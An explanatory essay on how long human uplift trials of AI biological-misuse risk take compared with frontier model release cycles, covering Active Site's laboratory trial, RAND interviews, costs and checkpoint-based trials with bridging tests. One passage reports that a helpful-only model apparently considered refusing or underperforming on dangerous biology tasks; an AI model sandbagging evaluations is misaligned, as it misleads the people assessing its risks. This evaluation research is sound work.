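# Running human uplift trials fast enough to keep up with AI model releases

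## What a human uplift trial is and how much time a release leaves for one

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers assign participants, usually at random, to work with or without the model, and compare how well the two groups do. Some trials study productivity at work. In AI safety, most use tasks that stand in for misuse, to find out whether a model would help someone carry out dangerous work, for instance in biology or computer hacking, that they could not manage alone. A careful trial takes months. Leading developers now release a new flagship model about every ten weeks, so a result often arrives after the model is on sale, and sometimes after a successor has replaced it.

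A simple example shows the parts. Suppose a team recruits 200 students with no laboratory experience and asks each of them to plan a harmless procedure that calls on the same skills as a dangerous one. A computer draws lots. One hundred students go into the model arm and may use the AI model as well as the internet, while the other hundred form the control arm and have the internet without AI. Assessors who do not know which arm a plan came from mark it as a pass or a fail. Thirty students pass in the model arm and twenty in the control arm. The team can state the uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

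- difference: 30% − 20% = 10 percentage points
- ratio: 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5

A reader needs both figures. If a model raised the pass rate from 1% to 3%, the difference would be only two points, but three times as many people would succeed, which matters when a single success could be catastrophic. Chance also affects the result. With a hundred people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval around that 10-point difference runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the team could not yet conclude that the model had helped.

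Random assignment matters because people who choose to work with AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who do not, and it evens out such differences on average. The choice of control matters just as much, since uplift is relative to what the control arm may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift studies or were running them, and found that controls vary widely. Some teams allow the control arm only a basic internet search, while others provide human experts or alternative software. Participants also know whether they have an AI model, so their expectations of it can affect their work. Researchers cannot recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, seven looked in some way at worst-case misuse,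 and the median sample was 110 people, so the example above is larger than the typical study.

Interest in these trials has grown because biology benchmarks, an easier source of evidence, no longer help rule out biological risk. These benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Luca Righetti, in an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that companies could until recently use them to help rule out that risk by showing that their models did worse than experts. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities, and models now beat experts on most such question sets. A high score is much harder to interpret than a low one, because a novice may not know what to ask the model, may not recognise a wrong answer, or may fail at the practical work that follows. A trial with real novices tests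 for all three problems at once.

Governments also have reasons to want better evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones available), and that state laws in New York and California require developers to report publicly on safety evaluations. Developers have also promised to tie their safeguards to the risks they measure. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its most capable generally available model, Anthropic acknowledges that people could misuse the model to build bioweapons and describes safeguards that block or limit its help in biology.

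In January 2024, OpenAI and the research institute RAND published the first trials on biological misuse, and each reported no statistically significant uplift from the models of the time.

A developer can rerun a benchmark on the next model almost at once, but a trial needs new participants. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking why a team had not also tested another model, which would have meant recruiting a new group. This need to recruit again is the main cause of the timing problem, which gets worse the faster new models are released.

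### The release calendar

The table below lists flagship releases by OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) and Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026); the Anthropic entries begin in August 2025. OpenAI's notes give no launch date for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5, so the table shows only the earliest or latest date consistent with other entries in the notes. The date for GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and the last date comes from Rojas' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

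| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-4.5 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| after 5 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 |
| by 19 November 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.1 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| by 10 January 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 |
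| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| by late May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |
| 9 July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 24 July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 |
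| November 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's ten releases in the table span 628 days, an average of 70 days apart. Anthropic's Opus models, from 4.1 to 5.5, came 69 days apart on average, and the shortest gap was 42 days. Since June 2026 Anthropic has also sold the more powerful Fable models, the first two of which came out 84 days apart. An eight-week trial that started the day GPT-5.6 Sol came out would have finished the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

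These figures are conservative because the table leaves out smaller and cheaper models, such as the GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra that OpenAI launched between its two Astra models, as well as Google and every other developer. Anthropic alone made 15 model launches between August 2025 and early October 2026, about one a month. Not every launch needs a trial, since a small model can rarely do anything that a larger one from the same company cannot. But a research team that wants to keep up with the most capable models has about ten weeks for each trial if it follows one developer, and less if it follows several.

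### How long testers have before a release

The release window is the time between a model being ready to test and its planned release. The turnaround time of a trial is how long a research team needs to get from first access to the model to a result that can inform a decision about it. If the turnaround time is longer than the release window, the developer has to make the launch decision without the trial's results.

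The time between the end of a model's training and its planned release is usually "days or few weeks", according to the essay for METR by Righetti, who helped run a large laboratory trial in 2025 during which four new frontier models launched. Outside testers often get only part of that time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers report having days with a model where they used to have weeks. They often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and a cap on its use stops them from running large tests in the time they have. Such a cap could badly hurt a human trial, because dozens of participants may need the model during the same session. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them, Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios.

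The model may also change during the window, which can leave less time to test the exact version that reaches the public. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that after early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI suggested that some of them had missed last-minute improvements.

Developers can lengthen a window when they are worried enough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its upcoming Astra model. It expanded its testing and released the model 27 days later. Anthropic went further with its Mythos class of models, which it at first gave to only a handful of organisations. A public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for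 general use* (2026). A staged release like this gives researchers far more time than an ordinary launch, if the developer gives them access during the restricted stage. In both cases, though, the developers were cautious mainly because of cybersecurity, and it is not clear that a developer would wait as long for the result of a biology trial.

The nearest thing to an official figure for the time available before a release is 30 days. The US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the federal government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". The general public might get the models later still, so the time before a public launch could exceed 30 days. Skadden's *New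 AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for this period.

Thirty days is the maximum under the order, and a developer may offer fewer or none, since the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The access goes to the government, so an independent research team running an uplift trial would need a separate arrangement. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers based on their hacking ability, so a model that raised concerns only about biology might not qualify.

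Much longer access does exist for another kind of test. In November 2026 OpenAI began hosting four outside organisations for what it calls embedded assessments. Apollo Research, one of the four, describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying models during training, testing and internal use. That would be long enough for many uplift trials, but Apollo Research is examining whether models try to subvert human control, which requires no human participants, and OpenAI still sets the terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

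### Three clocks

"Too late" can mean three different things for a trial, depending on what its result is supposed to influence.

The tightest deadline is the release decision, which needs a result within days or weeks so that the developer can still delay the launch or strengthen the model's safeguards. Missing this deadline is less serious when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because it can switch the model off within hours, although that does not undo any help users have already received. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July. Righetti relies on this reversibility in proposing larger trials about twice a year, with benchmarks in between, on the grounds that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. The METR essay concedes that this argument fails where a release cannot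 be undone or where the stakes between trials are too high.

A more generous deadline is the arrival of a successor, about ten weeks after launch. People keep using the older model after that. Opus 4.1 remained available in Anthropic's Claude app for over five months, and OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026, sixteen months after its release. But GPT-5.1, which first appears in OpenAI's notes in November 2025, was gone from ChatGPT by 11 March 2026. Older models can also answer some of the questions put to newer ones. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a biology question put to Fable 5.2, Opus 5 usually answers it, so Anthropic could still learn something about a product it sells today from a trial of Opus 5. If a trial finds that a model gives novices substantial help, a more capable successor with similar safeguards probably does too. A finding of no uplift is much weaker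 evidence about the successor, which may be the first model that does help.

The last deadline is the spread of comparable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI writes that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt. Once a model with the same abilities is free to download, tightening the safeguards on the original achieves little, because a determined user can switch to the open model. A trial can still guide defences that do not depend on any one developer, but its control arm then needs access to a capable open model, because a control arm with only the internet would overstate what the new release adds. A developer that publishes its own model's weights, as OpenAI did with two gpt-oss models in August 2025, cannot withdraw them later, so a trial can affect that decision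 only if it finishes before the release.

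## Where the months go in a full-length trial

The fullest public account of a long trial comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. In the summer of 2025 it ran the large laboratory trial that Righetti worked on. Participants spent eight weeks in the laboratory, but the whole project took four people more than a year, and the paper came out six months after the last session.

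### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) help people with almost no laboratory experience do the practical work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers split this work into five tasks and used low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the main measure was whether a participant completed all three.

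The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After the participants completed safety training and a four-hour course in using AI models, an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to the model arm and 76 to the control arm. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions, 156 hours in all, between 26 June and 22 August 2025. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, and had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

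The control arm could search the internet on laptops that blocked AI tools and messaging. The model arm had the internet plus the frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial, all with their safety filters switched off. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the assessors did not. Two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples together before anyone tested them.

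Four people in the model arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the control arm (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and nine successes are too few to show much either way. The 95% confidence interval for the model arm's success rate relative to the control arm's ran from about a quarter to 2.6 times. Active Site points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

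The team also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once and estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But the estimate is consistent with the step-level results, where the arm with AI access had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Together, the results suggest that the models of mid-2025 probably gave novices modest help rather than a great deal.

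### Before the first session and after the last

In his essay for METR, Righetti estimates that a full-length trial takes four people over a year of dedicated work. That covers designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval, recruiting participants and running the sessions.

The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session and 180 days after the last. The sessions took up about a quarter of those 237 days, and OpenAI and Anthropic released six flagship models over the same period. The model arm started with Claude Opus 4 and o3, and by publication Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

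A smaller trial does not avoid this problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees and a three-day task. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished at the first attempt, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. The groups were too small for either result to show whether o1 helped. By the time the paper came out in December 2025, OpenAI had already released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing, reviewing, running and interpreting such a study takes "weeks to months", and conclude that nobody could do this for every new release.

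Analysis can also continue long after publication. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) appeared more than fourteen months after Active Site's last session. It reports on a new reading of the participants' chats and notebooks by the nonprofit SecureBio and RAND. One step of the trial involved no laboratory work, only choosing the right materials. The original analysis counted only four people in the model arm as having failed it, because it gave credit to anyone who had requested the right materials, even among several wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong ones. Poor advice from the models may therefore explain some of the failures that readers had attributed to a lack of practical skill. SecureBio and RAND also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the 2025 finding of little uplift may not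 apply to them.

### Which stages come round again

A team that plans to test one model after another can do some of this work once and reuse it. The table below lists the stages in order.

| Stage | When a new model arrives | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | Reuse | The same tasks serve until they become too easy or too widely known |
| Piloting | Reuse | A completed trial shows how hard the tasks are |
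| Ethics and biosafety review | Reuse, if the approval covers later models | Changes to the trial plan need fresh approval |
| Recruitment | Repeat, but partly in advance | People who have done the tasks are no longer novices |
| Safety training | Repeat, but possibly in advance | Every new participant needs it |
| Sessions | Repeat | Participants need the model itself |
| Grading | Repeat | The criteria and equipment carry over |
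| Analysis | Repeat | The plan and computer code carry over |
| Hazard review | Repeat | Each result may reveal something different |
| Publication | Repeat | A developer can act on a result before the public sees it |

The largest savings come from task design and piloting, because a good task is hard to find. The Los Alamos team wanted a task that almost nobody in the control arm could finish, so that any help from the model would stand out. Their task was too easy. Most volunteers without AI completed it, although staff helped those who got stuck. The team concluded that finding a task both hard enough and realistic enough would take "an immense investment" in testing candidate tasks on volunteers. Active Site's tasks were harder than expected. Its pilot work had suggested that about 19% of the control arm would complete the core sequence, roughly three times the share that did. On the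 second day, the team had to relax the rule for moving on from the first task because so few people were passing it.

Asking experts is no substitute for piloting. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 77 forecasters and specialists expected before they saw the results. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the model arm would finish. Virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. One of the practitioners RAND interviewed suggested using AI agents as extra pilot participants, which could expose a badly designed task within days. Relying on agents to judge how hard novices will find a task would be risky, since agents may fail at different steps than people do.

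The first full trial helps every later one because it shows how a large group of novices performs. Active Site has also published its analysis code, which it wrote before learning who was in which arm, so later teams can start from it.

Recruitment is different because participants cannot be reused. Active Site accepts only people with very little laboratory experience, and after eight weeks of sessions a participant has too much to qualify again. Its advert for new participants, *Summer Humanities Fellow*, went online on 7 May 2026, seven weeks before the study was due to begin on 26 June. For the next round, *Research Protocol Technician* set an application deadline of 4 September and a start date of 24 September, which left 20 days for the last interviews and offers. After a year's experience, Active Site still kept the original format of four hours a day for eight weeks in both rounds.

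Hazard review is the stage whose length is hardest to predict. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the 2025 trial, said before the results were known that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review them. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says this review would determine whether and when the results came out. A finding of no clear uplift is fairly easy to release. If a trial found that a model helped novices a great deal, the board would have more reason to hold back details, so the most important results could take the longest to reach the public.

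### A timetable with and without preparation

The next table estimates how much time preparation could save. It compares a first trial, which starts from nothing when the team gets access to a model, with a repeat for which the team has prepared everything it can. Durations are in weeks. Those without a label come from Active Site's trial or its 2026 adverts, and the rest, including the zeros, are assumptions made for illustration. In the first column, the four stages after the sessions add up to 26 weeks, which is the gap between Active Site's last session and its paper, but the split between the stages is a guess.

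| Stage | First trial | Fully prepared repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Task design | 12 (assumed) | 0 |
| Piloting | 8 (assumed) | 0 |
| Ethics and biosafety review | 6 (assumed) | 0 |
| Recruitment and safety training | 7 | 1 (assumed) |
| Sessions | 8 | 8 |
| Grading | 1 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| Analysis | 9 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
| **Total until the developer has a result** | **51** | **11** |
| Hazard review | 4 (assumed) | 1 (assumed) |
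| Writing and publication | 12 (assumed) | 4 (assumed) |
| **Total until publication** | **67** | **16** |

Preparation cuts the turnaround from about a year to 11 weeks. A real first trial might finish somewhat sooner than the table shows, because a team can do some stages at the same time. The one week for recruitment assumes that screened and trained people are already waiting. If the team had to advertise for them after getting the model, the prepared trial would take 17 weeks.

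Eleven weeks is still longer than the average gap of about ten weeks between flagship releases. A team that got the model on launch day would have its result a week after the successor arrived. If the team got access 30 days before launch, it would have the result about seven weeks after launch, or about three weeks before the successor. That is early enough to affect the safeguards on a model people are still using, but much too late to inform the decision to release it.

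Sessions take eight of the eleven weeks, and preparation can't shorten them. Working eight hours a day, participants could put in 156 hours in about four weeks, which would cut the total to seven weeks. But some steps take several days however long people stay in the laboratory, because living cells need time to grow. Active Site also ran separate morning and afternoon groups in the same space, so full days would require either twice the space or half as many participants at a time. Hong and colleagues suggest that future trials may need to last longer, to give novices enough time to finish. A much shorter trial is possible with easier or purely written tasks, but it would measure something different.

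### What practitioners told RAND

Other research teams have run into the same conflict. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues conducted interviews in July and August 2025, while Active Site's participants were at work. They found potential interviewees through published uplift studies and asked each interviewee to suggest others. Of the 53 people they approached, 16 agreed to interviews, which lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two researchers separately coded every transcript for recurring problems and solutions. Even this small study took about seven months after the interviews ended to appear as a RAND working paper.

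One of its main findings is that it is hard to make a study both fast and rigorous. A careful study of a long, realistic task may take "months or years from design to completion", and in that time both the model and the question policymakers want answered can change. A quick study avoids this, but its design is somewhat less thorough. The interviews cannot show how much rigor a team loses for each week it saves, because they collected practitioners' experience and did not compare fast trials with slow ones.

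A team cannot rerun a trial as it would a benchmark, whose questions stay the same from one model to the next. Besides needing new recruits, the team has to account for changes in people's skill with AI. An interviewee said that even the same group would perform differently six months later, because they would be more used to working with AI. If a model arm in 2026 did better than Active Site's did in 2025, the cause might be the new model or the participants' greater skill with AI. The team would also need a new control arm, because the internet changes too.

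Only one of the 16 interviewees worked at an AI company, although the researchers tried several times to recruit more. Companies run some of these trials themselves and do not always publish them, so the interviews provide little information about how fast a developer can work with its own model and staff. The study is also not fully independent of the Active Site trial, because Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal co-authored both.

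### Staff or money

Righetti argues that the main obstacle to running more trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, and that cost matters less. He compares the Active Site trial's $1.9 million cost with that of two leading biology benchmarks, an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He argues that reusing benchmarks saves less money than it might seem to, because models now beat most of them within months and someone has to keep paying for new ones.

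Active Site's own hiring supports Righetti's point about staff. In 2026 it advertised for its first chief of staff, who would run the logistics of its studies, especially recruitment and screening. According to the advert, *Chief of Staff*, the hire would "build repeatable systems so each study runs more smoothly than the last". The organisation behind the largest trial of its kind was evidently still building the operations team it would need to run trials regularly. However, Righetti has an interest in the question, because he helped to run the trial and uses the essay to encourage people to apply to Active Site.

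His argument about cost is weaker for a series of trials than for a single one. He writes that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once the participants are in place. That is true if the same people use both models, but to measure a new model separately, the team has to pay for another arm. At the $26.25 an hour that Active Site offered in 2026, 156 hours of work cost $4,095 per person before bonuses. An extra arm of 77 people would add about $315,000 in wages. Wages for all 153 participants would come to about $627,000, a third of the 2025 trial's total cost.

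Keeping a team ready between trials also costs money. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026), a newsletter on catastrophic biological risks, reports that Active Site has taken on eight people, including interns and a laboratory operations manager, and moved into 15,000 square feet of laboratory and office space. Trials with experts would cost even more. One of RAND's interviewees had recruited law students for a study of legal work because practising lawyers were too expensive.

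Righetti's claim is therefore most convincing for novice trials run once or twice a year. Two a year at the 2025 price would come to $3.8 million, which the largest AI companies could easily share, but money alone would not quickly produce people who know how to run the trials. A team testing every flagship model would need about five trials a year for each developer it followed. Since each trial has eight weeks of sessions, a team following two developers would have to run some at the same time, with more laboratory space and a second set of staff. Money would also become a serious limit at that pace.

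## Trials run on pre-release checkpoints

A developer can start a trial before it finishes training a model by giving participants a checkpoint, or snapshot, which is a copy of the model saved during training. The sessions then don't have to fit between the end of training and the launch. But the participants use a version that the public will never see, so the developer also has to argue that the result applies to the version it releases.

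Anthropic describes this approach in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the company ran its human trials on an earlier checkpoint because such trials take longer than automated tests.

### From checkpoint to result

The procedure has six steps:

1. The developer chooses a checkpoint that seems close to the final model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied on automated test scores and on what its staff knew about the differences between checkpoints.
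2. It makes a helpful-only model, a version without the safeguards that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests. Refusals could otherwise hide what the model is able to do.
3. It freezes this version, so that every participant works with the same model from the first session to the last.
4. It gives participants access through an interface that it controls. Security matters more than in an ordinary trial, because the model is both secret and willing to answer dangerous questions.
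5. Experts grade the participants' work while engineers go on training the model.
6. Once the final version exists, the developer runs the same automated tests on it and on the trial's checkpoint. These are called bridging tests. If the scores are similar, the developer concludes that the trial result holds for the released model too.

The time this gains depends on how early a usable checkpoint exists. Anthropic gave its staff a first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Its main biology trial involved 16 hours of work over three days, which fits easily into that period even with time for grading. A laboratory trial like Active Site's takes about 11 weeks even when fully prepared, so to finish by 7 April it would have needed a checkpoint about five weeks before Anthropic's staff had one. An earlier checkpoint gives a team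 more time, but the model also goes through more training between that checkpoint and release.

Outside teams usually start later. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release, to test how well the model could do AI research. A written trial of 16 hours per person could just about fit into that time if participants and graders were already waiting.

### What must hold for the result to carry over

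Suppose a trial finds that a checkpoint gives people little help. To conclude that the released model is no more helpful, the developer has to accept five claims:

1. The trial correctly measured how much the checkpoint helped its participants.
2. The released model does about as well as the checkpoint on the bridging tests.
3. If later training had made the model more useful to people, the bridging tests would have shown it.
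4. The helpful-only checkpoint was at least as useful as the released model would be to someone who got past its safeguards.
5. Users of the released model will have no better tools than the participants had.

A trial that finds that the checkpoint helps participants a lot depends on fewer of these claims than a reassuring result, which depends on all five. Later training probably won't remove an ability that the checkpoint already has, so the developer can start strengthening its safeguards at once.

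Chance can hide a real difference between two versions of a model on a bridging test. Suppose the checkpoint and the released model each answer 57% of 300 questions correctly. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +8 points. The released model could therefore be noticeably better even though the scores are identical. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take about 2,100 questions, or fewer if the developer compares the two versions question by question. Before seeing any scores, a developer should decide how large a difference would matter and check that the tests can rule it out.

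The software used to run a test can also shift the scores. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic updated the way it ran the Virology Capabilities Test. Under the new set-up, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order even though the models were the same. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful. A developer therefore has to run both versions under the same set-up, and shouldn't read much into a gap of a few hundredths.

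The hardest claim to defend is that bridging tests would show any important gain. Anthropic's results give some idea of how closely test scores follow the help people get. The table below compares three of its models on automated biology tests and, where the figures exist, in a human trial. A critical failure is a mistake that would by itself make a participant's written plan fail, so lower numbers are better in the last row.

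| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Second long virology task | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Average critical failures by people using the model | 6.6 | 4.3 | – |

On the two long tasks, Mythos Preview scored only 0.02 and 0.03 higher than Opus 4.6, but people who worked with it had about a third fewer critical failures. Only results on the Virology Capabilities Test suggested a gain of that size. A developer that relied on the two long tasks as its bridge would have judged the models nearly equal.

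Mythos 5 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview on all three tests, yet an outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte found it more capable overall. Anthropic attributes the lower scores to Mythos 5's shorter answers on the long tasks, not to lost ability. Those answers often left out small steps that the marking scheme rewards.

These comparisons are between different models, which usually differ more than two checkpoints of one model do. The human figures are also imprecise, because only ten people used Opus 4.6 and twelve used Mythos Preview. Still, the table gives little reason to trust that people get the same amount of help when the test score stays the same.

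### When the helpful-only version is the weaker one

A helpful-only model should show the most that an attacker could get out of the model, but making it may reduce its abilities somewhat. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of dangerous biology tasks. It saw the same problem with Mythos 5.1, and in both cases judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

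For Mythos 5.1, however, the problem affects the evidence that Anthropic relies on most. Anthropic concluded that this model could not replace scarce specialists partly because it had few new ideas, showed poor judgment and was overconfident. Testers saw these faults mostly in the helpful-only version, although other versions also had some of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the faults "may be more pronounced" in the helpful-only version. If so, the released model may have better judgment, and an attacker who got past its safeguards would get more help than the exercise suggested.

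Comparing the two versions directly would help to settle this, but Anthropic writes in a footnote to the Mythos 5 system card that it "did not directly compare" them. It expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have broadly similar abilities. The human trials and the automated tests on known weapons used the earlier helpful-only version, while the automated tests on new weapons used the final model. Two months earlier, Anthropic had compared test scores to reach the same judgment about Mythos Preview.

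Even that comparison is hard for outsiders to check. For each automated test on Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the highest score that any version achieved. This is a cautious way to estimate what the model can do, but it doesn't show how close the trial's checkpoint came to the released model.

Comparing a helpful-only checkpoint with the finished product also mixes two changes. The product has had more training, which may raise its score, but it also has safeguards, which may lower its score on dangerous questions, so the two effects could cancel out. To separate them, a developer can make a helpful-only model from the final version and compare it with the trial's checkpoint. Any difference would then come mainly from the later training.

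### Changes in tools

The participants' tools matter as well as the model. In the Mythos Preview trials, participants had web search and research tools. Anthropic also had the model attempt the written task alone five times, with more tools, to find out whether better tools would close the gaps in people's work. These attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures, against 4.3 for the people who used the model. The difference is small, and five attempts are too few to show whether the extra tools helped.

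Later results suggest that tools can hold people back. In the exercise for Mythos 5.2, teams reported "significant operational issues" that Anthropic traced partly to particular products and tools. Anthropic also expects that better prompting and software could probably fix some of the faults testers reported with Mythos 5, such as made-up citations and losing track of requirements in long sessions. A company could release such software months after the model, and the original trial would then understate the help people get from the same model.

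The attempts without people could also serve as a better bridging test than most automated tests, because they used the trial's own task and marking scheme rather than something related. A developer could have the trial's checkpoint and a helpful-only version of the final model each attempt the task many times, within days and without new participants. If the final version made far fewer critical failures, the developer would know that the trial result was out of date. The test would not detect changes that help only when a person is involved, such as clearer explanations or a greater readiness to correct a user's mistake.

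A developer could ask a few experts to compare a trial's checkpoint with the final model. Some of the biology experts who tested Mythos 5.1, for example, had also tested Mythos 5, and they rated the newer model's help as equal or lower. Such comparisons would be subjective, but they would come from people who knew both versions.

### The case for fixed versions

Practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed for RAND wanted developers to guarantee access to fixed versions of their models. Companies often update a model after release, or change the instructions and tools around it. If that happens during a trial, later participants use a different system from earlier ones, and it is unclear which version the result describes.

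Active Site added two new models during its trial sessions. This kept the trial up to date, but its result comes from a changing group of models, so no single bridging test could extend that result to a later model.

A guarantee of access to the model would have to outlast the trial to be fully useful. To relate an old trial's results to a new model, a team has to test both models under the same set-up, possibly a year after the last session. Anyone who doubts the result may also want to put the participants' questions to the original model again. The developer would therefore have to keep an old helpful-only model secure and available when it would rather use the computing power for something else. Storing the model and running it only on request would cost less than offering it continuously.

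The developer should also give each version a public label and state which one the participants used. In the Mythos 5.1 card, for example, Anthropic writes in one place that it ran all its risk evaluations on the final snapshot, and in another that participants "generally" used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. With labelled versions, readers could tell which description applied to each result.

### The published trials

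The table below lists the human trials and related exercises that Anthropic ran for its models from May 2025 to November 2026. The details for Claude Opus 4 come from its own system card, and those for Opus 4.5 come from the Mythos Preview card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for the newest model, which Anthropic announced on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable so that anyone can use it.

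| Model and release | Task | People with the model | Internet-only control | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May 2025 | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | 8–10 | 8–10 | Up to 2 days | Score about 2.5 times the control's |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Written virology protocol | 10 | 11 | 16 hours over 4 days | 5.6 critical failures |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Written virology protocol | 12, plus 10 with Opus 4.6 | 6 | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |
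| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Plan for a biological attack | 10 | None described | Up to 16 hours | No plan both greatly helped by the model and likely to work |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Plan for a biological attack | 5 teams of 3 | None described | Not stated | Every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Plan for a chemical attack | 7 | 3 | Not stated | Moderate help overall |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Protecting a crop from disease | 6 teams of 2 | None described | 16 hours | Two of three generalist teams beat every specialist team |
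| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Protecting a crop from disease | 5 teams of 2 | None described | 16 hours | Specialists slightly ahead |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Two scientific scenarios | 16 in each | None described | 16 hours | No report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility |

These exercises all produced written work, so they cannot show whether a participant could carry out a plan in a laboratory. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect written protocol and a successful experiment. But written exercises are faster, since sixteen hours of work is about a tenth of what Active Site asked of each participant.

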